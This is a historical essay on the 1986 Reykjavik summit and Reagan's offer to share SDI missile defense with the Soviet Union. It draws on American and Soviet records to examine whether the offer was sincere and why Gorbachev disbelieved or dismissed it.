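| The parting | Gorbachev sends his regards to Nancy Reagan | Reagan says he thinks Gorbachev never wanted an agreement |

The American memorandum makes the end of the summit more polite than the Soviet transcript does. Both sides had reasons to care how they would look. Tom Simons, the American note-taker, finished his memorandum three days after the meeting. There is also a second version, which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986) calls unusual and suggests may reflect American sensitivity about how people would later interpret the summit. The Soviet text became public seven years later, when a Moscow journal printed it from the Gorbachev Archive, according to the heading of the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks Part 4* (1993).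 Although it reads like a play script, it is not necessarily verbatim.

The interpreters also made errors. On Saturday afternoon the American interpreter gave a proposed limit on warheads as 7,500 when Reagan had said 6,000, and left out a line in which Reagan welcomed Soviet willingness to cut heavy missiles. Gorbachev questioned the number and Shultz corrected it. An error in translating the offer to share missile defense could have gone unnoticed, but Gorbachev's reply about oil equipment and dairies shows that he understood the offer well enough.

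When the American and Soviet records agree on what was said, they are very probably right, because the two governments had opposed interests. This agreement matters for the discussion of eliminating all nuclear weapons, which became a public quarrel within weeks. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Dispute Reagan's Iceland Position* (1986), an American official said that the leaders had discussed the idea but that the United States had never formally proposed it. In both records, Reagan raises it himself. The evidence is equally strong that the leaders did not discuss sharing missile defense at the end of the summit, because neither note-taker recorded it and neither had an obvious reason to leave it out.

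The evidence for Geneva is weaker because the exchanges quoted from there rest on American notes alone. No record of this kind can establish what a speaker believed. Gorbachev told Reagan that he did not take the offer seriously. He might have meant it, or he might have found it a convenient argument against a program he wanted to stop anyway. The notes also cannot establish whether Reagan would have kept his word.

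### Disbelief and the testing dispute

The talks broke down over testing. Reagan suggested leaving the meaning of permitted testing to a later meeting in Washington, but Gorbachev told him there was no package without agreement on that point. In both records, Gorbachev says at the end of the session that he will sign in two minutes if Reagan gives way on testing.

Gorbachev told Reagan that he did not believe the offer to share, but a day later he still offered to sign an agreement. The Soviet draft restricted what the Americans could do during the ten years, so he could sign it without trusting anything they said about the years after.

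Gorbachev's disbelief in the offer to share helps explain why he cared so much about restricting tests. He feared that at the end of the ten years the United States would have a tested defense ready to deploy, while the Soviet Union would have nothing. If he had been sure of receiving the same system, American tests would have seemed less threatening and might even have been useful to him. Sharing was the main thing Reagan could offer in return for the freedom to test, but Gorbachev considered the offer almost worthless.

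Gorbachev probably would not have accepted the tests that evening even if he had believed Reagan's promise to share the defense. He did not want a shield, he objected to weapons in space whoever owned them, and he had to defend the agreement in Moscow. Believing the promise would have weakened his case against testing, but he would still have had these reasons to refuse.

Savranskaya and Blanton, who think Reagan's offer was apparently sincere, ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had "pocketed" it. They suggest that the United States would then have been under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from its own military and foreign policy establishment. But by Sunday evening there was no sharing clause for Gorbachev to accept. Reagan had spoken of a binding treaty on Saturday and again on Sunday morning, but he did not put the clause in, so Gorbachev would have had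 to ask for it. The American records do not show him doing so, although it would have been an easy way to find out how serious the Americans were. He had a reason not to ask. Negotiating over his share of SDI would have meant accepting that SDI would exist, and he told Reagan he did not see why the two sides should "sign on blindly" to it.

During the experts' overnight talks, Georgy Arbatov, one of the Soviet advisers, told Paul Nitze that the American plan, under which testing would continue while the missiles were eliminated, required "an exceptional level of trust", and that the Soviets could not accept it. His objection covered much more than sharing, because Moscow would have had to trust American intentions throughout the ten years before any promise to share came due.

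The two sides may also have been closer on testing than they sounded. The Soviet draft banned tests in space. In discussion Gorbachev went further and, according to the Soviet transcript, refused to allow work in the atmosphere either. In his last offer he again mentioned only space, and nobody raised the difference. On 30 October, less than three weeks later, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at ground ranges, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say this largely accepted Reagan's formulation, which seems too strong, since SDI's planners wanted to test in space. It was still a serious concession, but nothing in their account connects it to the promise to share.

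## What the American government's own papers show

At Reykjavik, Reagan offered Gorbachev a binding treaty on sharing missile defense. His officials had already spent months studying how the United States might share it. In July 1986 they had turned down the one specific scheme they had and promised Reagan they would look for a better one. Many of their papers are in a volume of State Department records published in August 2025. Wilson (2025), who had spent about fourteen years compiling the volume, introduced it in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*.

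### Joint control

The scheme came from George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. On 17 December 1985, four weeks after the Geneva summit, he wrote to Reagan suggesting that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control space-based missile defenses.

Keyworth had worked on a related paper that autumn with Herbert Meyer, vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts combine the work of the American intelligence agencies. *IIM on Possible Soviet Actions Related to the US Strategic Defense Initiative* shows that Meyer had earlier set the agencies to work on how Moscow might respond to SDI. On 3 October he sent the new paper to William Casey, the director of the CIA. According to the Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, a list of sources for the State Department volume, Meyer told Casey that he and Keyworth had considered adding a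 paragraph on the technology of joint control but left it out because it would "confuse and divert the reader". Their basic point, he wrote, was that "this is a political proposal".

The missing paragraph was hard to write because the effect of joint control depends on how it works. Suppose the shield operates only when both governments turn a key. Washington then could not launch a first strike and use the shield to stop the retaliation, which is the reassurance Moscow wanted. But Moscow could attack and not turn its key, which would make the shield useless against the country Americans most wanted protection from.

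If either government can switch the shield on alone, Americans keep their protection, but an American president could also attack the Soviet Union and use the shield against its retaliation. Each side would in effect have its own shield, but the two crews would share one set of satellites, and each would wonder whether the other had tampered with them.

### What Reagan asked for in June 1986

By May 1986 the White House had ordered a study of sharing. In the CIA's *Sharing SDI* (1986), a short exchange of memos, Casey wrote that the acting science adviser, John McTague, had called him about a study on "how to go about sharing SDI" and wanted someone from the CIA to join it. Casey thought this person should have technical and scientific competence. The agency's head of weapons research replied the next day that some people were already attending the meetings, and that Casey also needed someone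 with "some political savvy to watch out for your interests". Casey's phrase suggests that the White House had asked how to share SDI and had not reopened the question of whether to share it. The reply suggests that the CIA attended partly to protect itself.

Reagan discussed the subject with his senior advisers on 6 June at a meeting of the National Security Planning Group, the small circle in which he discussed the most sensitive decisions. In Weinberger's account, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, Reagan asks his advisers to think of anything they could offer to show that the United States did not want to be able to strike first. He then suggests inviting the Soviets to watch the tests, telling them that deployment depended on the total and verified elimination of nuclear weapons, and making the defense available to them and to the world once it worked.

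Weinberger suggested in brackets that the United States could promise never to put a system in space designed to kill people on earth. This would have met part of Gorbachev's complaint at Geneva that space weapons could also hit targets on the ground, without requiring the Americans to hand anything over.

After a second meeting, on 12 June, Poindexter circulated a summary of what Reagan wanted. According to the text in the State Department's note, Reagan believed that the Soviets opposed SDI because "they genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage". He wanted a "dramatic new proposal" to counter that fear, ready for the arms talks in September. Both sides would continue their research and invite each other to their tests. Neither would deploy a defense until they had agreed to reduce ballistic missiles, and each step of deployment would then accompany a step of actual cuts.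 Once the tests had shown that the system worked, the side that had it would share it, and eventually all "responsible nations" would have it.

In six days the condition for deployment had weakened from eliminating all nuclear weapons to reducing missiles in phases. For years both countries would have had missile defenses as well as missiles, the stage that the Office of Technology Assessment considered most dangerous. But the Soviets would have received the system itself while they still had missiles to fall back on, which was more generous than anything Reagan offered Gorbachev later that year.

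Shultz went to see Reagan the next day, worried that he had not made himself clear. He said his key aim was "how to lock in SDI" for later administrations. He thought the United States could accept a pledge to stay in the ABM Treaty for five or six years, because a decision on deployment was that far off. Reagan said this sounded similar to his own idea, which was that the two sides could agree by treaty to share the knowledge and watch each other's tests, and that the treaty would lock SDI in.

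At Reykjavik, Reagan tried to reassure Gorbachev about sharing by telling him that signing a treaty at once would bind their successors. In June, he and his advisers had valued this feature because it would also stop a later president or Congress from dropping SDI. One treaty could do both, but it would have protected SDI from the day it was signed, while Moscow would have waited years for the United States to share the technology.

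### Ten criteria

The study group reported in July. On 18 July, a week before Reagan's letter went to Gorbachev, William Tobey and Steven Steiner, two aides on the National Security Council staff, sent Poindexter a memorandum to sign. In it Poindexter told Reagan that Keyworth's idea had "a number of serious deficiencies". Depending on how joint control worked, the Soviets could covertly circumvent the defense so that it failed when the Americans needed it, or gain information that would help them design countermeasures.

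The group had also identified a wide range of other ways to share, from handing over research results to handing over the system's technology, and had drawn up ten criteria for judging them, in three categories. The table lists the criteria, with a rough assessment of how the simplest form of sharing, giving Moscow the designs while both sides still had missiles, would have fared.

| Group | What a sharing plan had to do | Would handing over the designs have passed? |
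|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Fit American strategy, be stable in a crisis and be verifiable | Depends on what the shields cover and whether they survive attack |
| Strategic | Leave allies as secure and alliances as strong as before | Doubtful; a Soviet shield would blunt British and French missiles |
| Strategic | Protect American intelligence capabilities, sources and methods | Doubtful, if the designs revealed what American sensors could see |
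| Strategic | Not undermine America's ability to build an effective defense | Probably not |
| Strategic | Credibly express that the United States seeks no superiority | Yes |
| Technological | Comply with American technology-transfer policy | No |
| Technological | Give both sides access to advances, where appropriate | Yes |
| Technological | Be technically possible | Yes, once a system exists |
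| Technological | Be invulnerable to circumvention and countermeasures | Probably not |
| Cost | Not add more to the cost of a defense than the United States would gain | Unclear |

The worst conflict is between reassuring Moscow and obeying the rules on technology transfer. American policy was to keep advanced technology with military uses out of Soviet hands. Giving Moscow such technology would have been convincing evidence that Washington sought no advantage, because Washington would have been giving one up. For the same reason, the policy most clearly ruled out that gift. Gorbachev was guessing at this rule when he made his remark about oil equipment and dairies three months later, since he presumably had not seen the list.

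A president could have changed the policy, but the group required sharing to comply with it instead of asking what changes sharing would need. Poindexter also did not rank the ten criteria, so an official who disliked a proposal could choose any of them as grounds for objecting.

The demand for invulnerability to countermeasures was just as awkward. Before relying on an American-designed shield, a Soviet general would want to know which missiles it could stop, how many, and how it distinguished warheads from decoys. Someone planning to get Soviet missiles through the same shield would want the same information. Even the test visits that Reagan kept offering would have revealed some of it. The group raised this objection against joint control, but it applies at least as strongly to handing over the technology.

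Still, these were sensible things to ask, because sharing a missile defense without checking whether it would still work afterward would have been reckless. The group also put credible reassurance on the list, and Poindexter told Reagan that finding the best way to provide it was now the "overriding objective". He promised to evaluate other methods as quickly as possible, including other forms of joint control.

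It is hard, though, to think of a method that would have passed all ten and still reassured anybody. Sharing the results of some harmless research would have passed, but Moscow would have learned little from them about American intentions. A shield that the Americans ran and extended over Soviet cities might have passed too, but the Soviets would then have depended on the country they feared. The obvious solution was to get rid of the missiles first, since knowing how to beat a missile defense is worth much less to a country with no missiles.

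### From sharing the shield to scrapping the missiles

Reagan's advisers took that way out within days. In *National Security Decision Directive 250*, signed on 3 November 1986 and published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan wrote that while preparing the July letter he had at first concentrated on a concrete proposal to formalize his offer to share. Weinberger then "correctly pointed out" that it made little sense to share a defense with a country that insisted on keeping large numbers of missiles to defeat it. After more discussion, the advisers agreed that the letter should call for a plan to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles.

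Weinberger was right on the merits, and scrapping the missiles first is also much safer for the follower, as the arithmetic of a leaky shield shows. But his change made the offer depend on a demand the Soviets were unlikely to meet. By Weinberger's own account, Shultz had said at the 6 June meeting that the only thing the Soviets did really well militarily was build very large numbers of land-based intercontinental missiles. Wilson reports that in January 1987 Robert Gates, then acting director of the CIA, called it "highly unlikely" that Moscow would give up ballistic missiles and keep only bombers and cruise missiles. If Gates was right, the United States would probably never have had to keep its promise to share. Weinberger may not have seen this as a drawback.

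From then on, the detailed work was about other parts of the offer. In September, Linhard sent Poindexter the final version of a paper on the restraints that the July proposal would place on missile defense (Linhard, 1986, *Memorandum From Robert Linhard of the National Security Council Staff*). Poindexter told the agencies that a similar paper on eliminating ballistic missiles would follow and that a new directive would cover both topics, but he did not mention a paper on sharing.

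The November directive also did not mention sharing defenses with the Soviet Union when it described the world after 1996. Reagan wrote there that defenses would be insurance against hidden Soviet missiles and against missiles from third countries.

By contrast, staff did a great deal of work on eliminating missiles. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)* says that Reagan told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to devise a plan that added no risk and stayed within the existing defense budget. The chiefs disliked the whole idea. Wilson writes that at a meeting in December, the army's chief of staff put the cost of modernizing his ground forces faster at $180 billion. In April 1987 the chiefs reported, in about a hundred pages, that they could hold either the risk or the cost constant but not both. Carlucci, who had replaced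 Poindexter, advised Reagan to take the analysis no further until the Soviets showed some movement. Reagan's two conditions were together enough to stop this plan, and the study of sharing missile defense had ten conditions.

Reagan raised sharing again at a meeting in February 1987. According to the State Department's minutes, he now proposed an international SDI, designed to hit any missile from any country, with an international group to monitor the work. In principle this avoids the problem with the keys, because nobody has to decide whether to switch on a shield that fires at every missile. But everyone has to believe that its builders left no hidden way to disable it.

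His advisers responded politely. Shultz said the idea had to become more concrete before anyone could evaluate it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it would require "a new order of negotiation and a whole new set of specifics". Nitze expected the Soviets to pack the international group with countries they could influence. Carlucci said his staff were already working on the general idea in a closely held study code-named THRESHER RAIN. The minutes don't show what that study concluded, but they suggest that the advisers still had no agreed plan for sharing to present to Reagan seven months after Poindexter had promised to find the best method as soon as possible.

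Shultz then interpreted the promise in a way Reagan never had in public. He said they should stress that the United States was offering "to share the benefits of SDI, not the technology", and that eliminating ballistic missiles was itself the way for the whole world to share those benefits. On this reading, the Soviet Union would receive its share when the missiles were eliminated, and the United States would keep its promise without handing over any technology. The minutes record no objection from anyone present.

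### An offer without a delay

The July letter's pledge not to deploy a missile defense for about seven years would have taken effect long before any sharing. The pledge appalled some supporters of SDI. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, thought it would demoralize the program's backers in Congress and reduce SDI to a bargaining chip. In *Electronic Message From Peter Rodman of the National Security Council Staff*, Rodman told Poindexter about a long argument with Perle and suggested saying at a congressional briefing that afternoon that the United States had not pledged to delay SDI "in any sense", because the timetable matched "the schedule we expect to be on anyway". Rodman added that, if anything, the program might take longer.

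Shultz had made the same calculation in June. When the seven years came up at the February 1987 meeting, Weinberger said, "That offer entailed no real cost to the SDI program."

Weinberger was talking about the delay, not about sharing. He knew that sharing was different, and said later in the same meeting that "the idea of sharing has always scared the pants off some." American officials thought the part of the offer that would bind the United States at once required it to give up almost nothing. Sharing was the larger concession, but it was years away and depended on a condition that Moscow would probably refuse. The immediate commitment was therefore poor evidence of good intentions.

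Perle's reaction is evidence on the other side. If he was right about Congress, the pledge was politically damaging, and Reagan suffered some of that damage. On 6 August he met seventeen Republican lawmakers, several of whom thought he was moving too slowly. *Reagan pledges to deploy SDI, not trade it away* (Belcher and Strobel, 1986), in the Washington Times, reported that he promised to deploy SDI once research and testing were complete. Senator Malcolm Wallop, one of the program's strongest supporters, still called the meeting "basically a failure". Soviet diplomats could have read this report less than two weeks after the letter that was supposed to calm Soviet fears of deployment.

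In private the planning went further. In December 1986, the *Memorandum From the President's Acting Assistant for National Security Affairs (Keel)* briefed Reagan on Weinberger's plan for SDI. Under the plan, the United States would move to the broad reading of the ABM Treaty within a year or two, and would need "to break out of the Treaty altogether" when deployments began.

Reagan and his officials described the program differently. On 14 October, Reagan told journalists that the defense would go to all who felt a need for it. The same day, Tobey and Steiner, who had forwarded the sharing study three months before, sent Poindexter talking points on SDI. According to the State Department's note, they described the aim as effective defenses "for the U.S. and our allies". Reagan had warned against such inconsistency in *NSDD 172*, his May 1985 directive on presenting SDI. He wrote that if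 officials failed to give a coherent account of the program, they would create "misunderstanding and suspicion of our intentions".

### Did Reagan mean it?

Reagan probably meant his offer. The best evidence is that he kept raising the idea in secret meetings, where he had no voters or Soviets to win over. He raised it three times in eight days in June 1986 and again the following February, to people who mostly wished he would stop. The meetings were not perfectly private (in February Shultz refused to discuss one option because he was sure it would leak), but Reagan would have had little reason to keep giving his staff work on a promise he intended to break.

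The historian Paul Lettow reached the same view from a wider set of records. In *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a lecture at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lettow (2006) traced Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons back to 1945, when Reagan supported abolishing them and putting atomic energy under international control. In Lettow's account, Reagan wanted SDI first to make all nuclear weapons negotiable, and then to become a shared, international defense that would guarantee a world without them. Wilson was skeptical when he first read Lettow's book on Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons, but says that twenty years of studying the records have convinced him of that wish, which is not quite the same as a wish to share missile defense. Savranskaya and Blanton also judged the offer to share apparently sincere. The agreement among these historians carries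 some weight, but it is far from a consensus of the field.

Reagan had other motives too. Lettow says that Reagan and all his principal advisers came to see SDI as a source of leverage, and that Reagan had long wanted to exploit Soviet weakness in technology through an arms race. In December 1986 he told the Joint Chiefs that the Soviets could "join us in arms reduction or lose an arms race". He could have wanted both to pressure the Soviets and to share with them, if the sharing came after they had disarmed. But until then, his behavior would not have shown whether he meant to share or only wanted to win.

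Reagan also cared more about building the shield than about getting the Soviets to agree to it. In February 1987 Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait if Moscow turned down the international SDI. "Hell no!" Reagan said. "We would press forward."

The evidence that his government could have delivered is much weaker. According to Lettow, most of Reagan's advisers opposed his wish to share the defense, and many tried to talk him out of it or to "finesse" his aims by making them unattainable. That account may be too conspiratorial for some of what happened in 1986, since Weinberger had a good argument for his condition and the ten criteria were reasonable. But officials acting in good faith could have blocked the transfer as surely as saboteurs, because each requirement removed something that would have made the offer worth having.

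Reagan could have tested this while he was in office by ordering the release of some research results that the Soviets wanted and seeing whether the Pentagon complied. The study group had listed sharing research results among the more limited methods. In June 1986 he asked for a proposal to present at Geneva, and in February 1987 he asked for a study of an international system, but he did not order anyone to give the Soviets anything on either occasion.

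## What Soviet records show about the disbelief

Soviet leaders presumably never saw the ten criteria or heard Reagan argue with his advisers. He made them the offer in a letter in July 1986 and in person at two summits, but they gave it remarkably little attention in the autumn of 1986.

### A reply that left out the offer

Gorbachev answered Reagan's July letter on 15 September and listed missile defense first among his objections. He wrote that Reagan was proposing to keep the ABM Treaty for another five to seven years while continuing the work that would destroy it, and called this a roundabout way to military superiority. He wanted both sides to observe the treaty strictly for up to 15 years and keep their work in laboratories (at Reykjavik a month later he settled for ten years). He warned that if the Americans rushed into space with weapons, the Soviet Union would not help them and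 would do its utmost to make the effort futile. He did not mention sharing, although Reagan had meant his July letter to turn it into a treaty obligation.

The Politburo met on 14 October, two days after the summit. Gorbachev noted that on 13 October the members had received the records of his talks with Reagan, so they could have read his remark about milk factories. According to the working notes of the session (Politburo, 1986), he opened with a long report on why the talks had failed, how Soviet propaganda should use the failure, and what the armed forces should do next. He did not mention Reagan's offer. Neither did Yegor Ligachev, Andrei Gromyko or Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, though all three attacked SDI.

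One remark by Gorbachev may be an exception. While Chebrikov was speaking, Gorbachev said, "They also would like to pull us into the [competition with] the SDI". An editor added the words in brackets, and it is unclear who "they" were. Chebrikov had just brought up the Chinese, so Gorbachev may have meant them. If he meant the Americans, he could have been talking about the proposal to share. The Pacific Tribune (1986), a Canadian communist newspaper, printed an English version of his television address on the summit. In it, he complained that the Americans had again told the Soviet Union to "join the SDI" and accept a new agreement in place of the ABM Treaty. He listed this among the "familiar old sounds" of the Geneva negotiations.

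Soviet officials would have had little to discuss if they disbelieved Reagan's promise to share missile defense, or if they simply did not want the technology. A stronger guarantee might have persuaded officials who disbelieved the promise, but it would not have changed the minds of those who did not want the technology.

### Why the promise might be broken

Gorbachev told the Politburo on 14 October that the Americans hoped to use SDI to upset the balance of forces and gain superiority. Ligachev said they "dream of disarming us with the help of the SDI". Gorbachev had already said at his Reykjavik press conference that the Americans expected to break out into space and come out ahead, according to the American transcript in the Reagan Library's *Gorbachev Statements*. Anyone who believed this had to doubt the promise, because the United States would lose its advantage by sharing SDI. None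 of them said so at the Politburo meeting, but it follows directly from what they did say.

Gorbachev also described the American negotiators to the Politburo as people without conscience, whose line was "pressure, deceit, or greedy mercantilism". He may have put this accusation of bad faith more harshly because his colleagues were taking turns praising his toughness. He had been milder on the flight home, when, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, he said that he understood Reagan's domestic problems and that the president was not completely free in his decisions. His close aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote down these comments, which fit Gorbachev's remark to Reagan about a second American revolution.

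The best evidence of doubt about later presidents is still Korniyenko's question at Geneva, which is recorded in American notes. But Soviet military planners did consider what would happen if the United States kept an agreement only until it had gained the benefit. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* describes a January 1987 memorandum on the future of Soviet strategic missiles, from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. The planners worked through four cases. In the last, both countries cut their offensive forces by half, and the United States then withdraws from all the treaties.

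Military staffs plan for unlikely events, so planning for this case does not show that anyone expected it, but Moscow had recent reasons to take it seriously. In the summer of 1985, Washington's open debate over whether to abandon the SALT II limits on offensive weapons added to an impression in Moscow that arms control as a whole was falling apart. Podvig thinks the debate helped the Soviet defense industry win approval for its own missile defense and space programs that July. Reagan abandoned the limits the following year, and Gorbachev cited that decision in his television address when he accused the Americans of wanting to wreck the ABM Treaty too.

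### Oil rigs, machine tools and milk

Gorbachev's complaint about trade was his only argument that directly addressed sharing, and it can be checked. Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which restricted arms, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. The United States also had its own sanctions, which its allies often refused to copy.

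Gorbachev was largely right about oil equipment, though the obstacle was mainly American policy rather than CoCom. President Carter began requiring licenses for sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union in 1978. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped issuing them, and in June 1982 he tried to stop European companies from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline with equipment based on American designs. He lifted the pipeline sanctions that November after a bitter quarrel with his allies. American exporters still needed licenses at the time of Reykjavik, and the administration didn't drop the requirement until early 1987.

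His strongest example was "automatic machinery". CoCom restricted advanced computer-controlled machine tools because they can shape parts for weapons. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, broke the rules by selling the Soviets large milling machines with Norwegian controls. American officials later said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public in 1987.

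Gorbachev's complaint about milk factories was mostly rhetoric. Ordinary farm and dairy machinery generally fell outside the strategic controls, and American companies had sold farm equipment to the Soviet Union for decades. Reagan had ended Carter's partial grain embargo in April 1981, and in August 1986 he offered the Soviets wheat at a subsidized price. A day after his dairy remark, Gorbachev spoke of buying more American grain as a favor he could understand. The complaint had some basis, because a modern plant might contain restricted electronics. A 1974 law also made a dairy harder to finance by denying the Soviet Union normal tariffs and American government credit, though it did not prohibit the sale.

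Gorbachev's argument would have been stronger if he had talked about the technology in a missile shield instead of dairies. A shield needs fast computers, sensitive detectors and precision manufacturing, which were among the things the West guarded most closely.

Even so, a government could sensibly withhold machine tools to preserve an advantage and still share missile defense because, as Reagan said, keeping it to himself would be dangerous. US export policy is therefore better evidence about the people and rules that would have stood in the way than about what Reagan wanted. Gorbachev also may not have put much weight on the argument from export policy. He made it to Reagan in person, but not in his September letter, and not in his opening report to the Politburo, where he had good reason to explain why he had dismissed the offer.

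### Why an honest offer might not have helped

Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years, objected in the Politburo to people calling SDI a shield. "What kind of a shield it is?" he asked, in the translated notes, and said its purpose was completely different. Chebrikov said the side that dominated space could deliver the first strike, though he had just been talking about Chinese comments and may have been repeating them. Gorbachev had raised the same fear of space weapons at Geneva, and sharing the weapons would not have removed that fear.

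Gromyko was recommending a propaganda campaign when he said this. At the same meeting, Gorbachev reminded his colleagues that the plan for Reykjavik had been either to reach an agreement or to use the summit for "unmasking American positions". So the "Top Secret" label on the notes does not prove that the speakers believed everything they said.

Soviet research gives better reason to think the fear was real. In July 1985 the leadership approved a large group of space projects called SK-1000. According to Podvig, it included studies of what Soviet engineers called "space-strike weapons", designed to attack targets on earth from space. Soviet officials who knew of this work would naturally have suspected the Americans of doing the same. When Gorbachev demanded at Reykjavik that both sides keep space weapons in the laboratory, Soviet engineers had nearly finished Skif-DM, a spacecraft meant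 to test parts of an anti-satellite laser system in orbit. A state commission removed the weapon-like experiments in February 1987, probably because of the summit, and a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit that May.

Soviet experts also doubted that there would be much to share. Soon after Reagan's speech of March 1983, the commission that oversaw Soviet arms production asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess lasers and other beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had given up on their own missile defense laser in 1978, after it failed to reach the power needed to stop warheads. If Velikhov's group was right, the United States would have had no beam weapons to share at the end of the ten years discussed at Reykjavik. The estimate did not cover interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting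 it, which SDI's planners were also considering.

This doubt makes the Soviet position look odd, because a shield that will never work is not worth wrecking a summit over. Part of the explanation is that the Soviet defense industry wanted its own SDI, whatever the scientists thought of the American one, and Podvig finds that the political leaders could not restrain the industry. The program they approved in July 1985 was supposed to create, by 1995, the technical base for a layered missile defense in case the Soviet Union needed one. The government did not decide to deploy such a defense, but the program still does not fit well with Gorbachev's statement at Reykjavik that the Soviets would not pursue strategic defense. Stopping SDI would have taken away the industry's best argument. An American promise to deliver a shield some time after 1996 would not have done so, because a ministry that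 wanted to build its own could reasonably argue that the promise might fail.

A Soviet strategist could also have objected that the Americans would keep control of a shared missile defense, or would hand over an old version and keep the new one. Reagan's talk of "benefits" gave grounds for both suspicions. But Gorbachev raised neither in his September letter or in his opening report to the Politburo, and neither appears in Podvig's account of the defense papers. Although both are good objections, for now it would be guesswork to say that they influenced anyone in Moscow.

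Gorbachev may not have been free to accept in any case. A Hoover Press study of the Soviet preparations concludes that he and Chernyaev could override powerful institutions while working out the Soviet position, but that he probably could not go beyond his negotiating points once the Politburo had approved them.

### The cheaper answer

At Reykjavik Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union would answer a shield by different, asymmetrical means. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, his scientists had advised him that multiple warheads and decoys could defeat missile defenses easily and cheaply. Soviet design bureaus had been working on some countermeasures since at least 1984, but the government did not yet have a coordinated plan. Podvig dates the start of a coordinated effort to 14 October 1986, when the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry for proposals to speed up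 work on countering a layered American defense, especially its space-based part.

The results went to the Defense Council in July 1987. One program concentrated on missiles. Engineers would shorten the engine burn, when a missile is easiest to see, and rotate the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They also studied giving the heavy SS-18 missile eight second stages, so that the defense would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. A second program would attack the shield's satellites. Most of these projects used proven technology.

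By Soviet estimates, the anti-satellite program would cost about five percent as much as the ground-based missile defense program approved in 1985, and less than one percent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison makes the anti-satellite program look too cheap, because SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project, even the Mir space station. Industry officials probably included them because they thought the anti-SDI label would help with funding. Podvig also warns that cost figures for Soviet military programs are very unreliable. But even if the five percent estimate is several times too low, attacking a missile shield was still much cheaper than building one.

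Cheap countermeasures reduce the value of a shared shield as well as the danger of an American one. If a Soviet missile with eight second stages could get past the American system, a similar American missile could get past a Soviet copy of it. In 1985 Soviet officials were optimistic about their own system around Moscow and its planned successors, but by 1987 they estimated that these systems would play a much more limited role. They kept one kind of defense in the plan, a short-range system called Mozyr, which they were developing themselves. It would protect missile silos and so make a first strike less attractive.

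The Soviet position on SDI softened over the same months. In the weeks after Reykjavik, Soviet officials hinted in public that they might be flexible about testing, according to the CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik*. In November 1987 Gorbachev admitted on American television that the Soviet Union was doing similar basic research. He said that Moscow would never deploy such a system and still wanted the United States to scrap SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Researching Space Defenses, Gorbachev Says*. But he insisted that he would not negotiate over SDI with Reagan at their coming summit. The two leaders signed a treaty there eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Podvig credits the countermeasure plans with giving Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with reductions, though the Soviets put none of the planned changes to their missiles into service.

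| Reason for rejecting the offer | Best evidence | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The US refused ordinary trade | Gorbachev to Reagan, 1985 and 1986 | The promise would be broken |
| A later president would decide | Korniyenko at Geneva, 1985; indirectly, the planners' fourth case, 1987 | The promise would be broken |
| The US wanted superiority | Gorbachev and Ligachev in the Politburo, October 1986 | The promise would be broken |
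| The US would keep control, or share an outdated system | No direct evidence | Sharing would not help |
| SDI could put offensive weapons in space | Gorbachev at Geneva, 1985; Gromyko, October 1986; Soviet research from 1985 | Sharing would not help |
| SDI would not work | Velikhov's group, after 1983 | Sharing would not help |
| Countermeasures were cheaper | Scientists' advice by 1986; government programs in 1987 | Sharing would not help |

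Soviet diplomats and politicians mostly gave reasons to expect that the United States would break its promise, while the findings of Soviet scientists and engineers implied that the promise would be of little use even if kept. Gorbachev held both views by October 1986. The second view has better support in Soviet documents, and the case for it grew stronger in 1987, once the government had decided how to respond to a shield. By then a more believable offer would probably have made little difference. It might have made more in 1985, because the Soviet Union was starting a large missile defense program of its own and had not yet settled on a cheaper response.

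### How much SDI mattered in Moscow

Historians disagree about how much, if at all, SDI drove Soviet decisions. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* says the literature relied almost entirely on American sources, which left a lot of room for argument. Some writers, including Peter Schweizer in *Victory*, hold that SDI forced Moscow to make concessions by threatening it with a technological race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, who was the program's first chief scientist and so not a neutral judge, always felt that SDI had played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

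Podvig thinks SDI was mostly a hindrance. Soviet negotiators returned to arms talks after the 1983 walkout without significantly changing their positions, and he finds no sign in the documents that Moscow considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. Most of the Soviet response consisted of projects that already existed, and most of the new ones stayed on paper, so he doubts that the response added measurably to the burden on the economy. He also finds that shifting money from the military to civilian needs was not a prominent subject in internal discussions until about 1988.

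Chernyaev's diary is hard to reconcile with that last finding. On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev met the small group preparing the Soviet position. Chernyaev's record of his words is in the Gorbachev Foundation's *Октябрь 1986 года*, a Russian chronicle of that month. Gorbachev said that unless the Soviet Union stopped the next stage of the arms race, it would be drawn into a race beyond its strength and would lose, because it was already at its limit. He said the pressure on the economy would be "incredible". Ten days later he told the Politburo that the American hope of exhausting the Soviet Union was an illusion.

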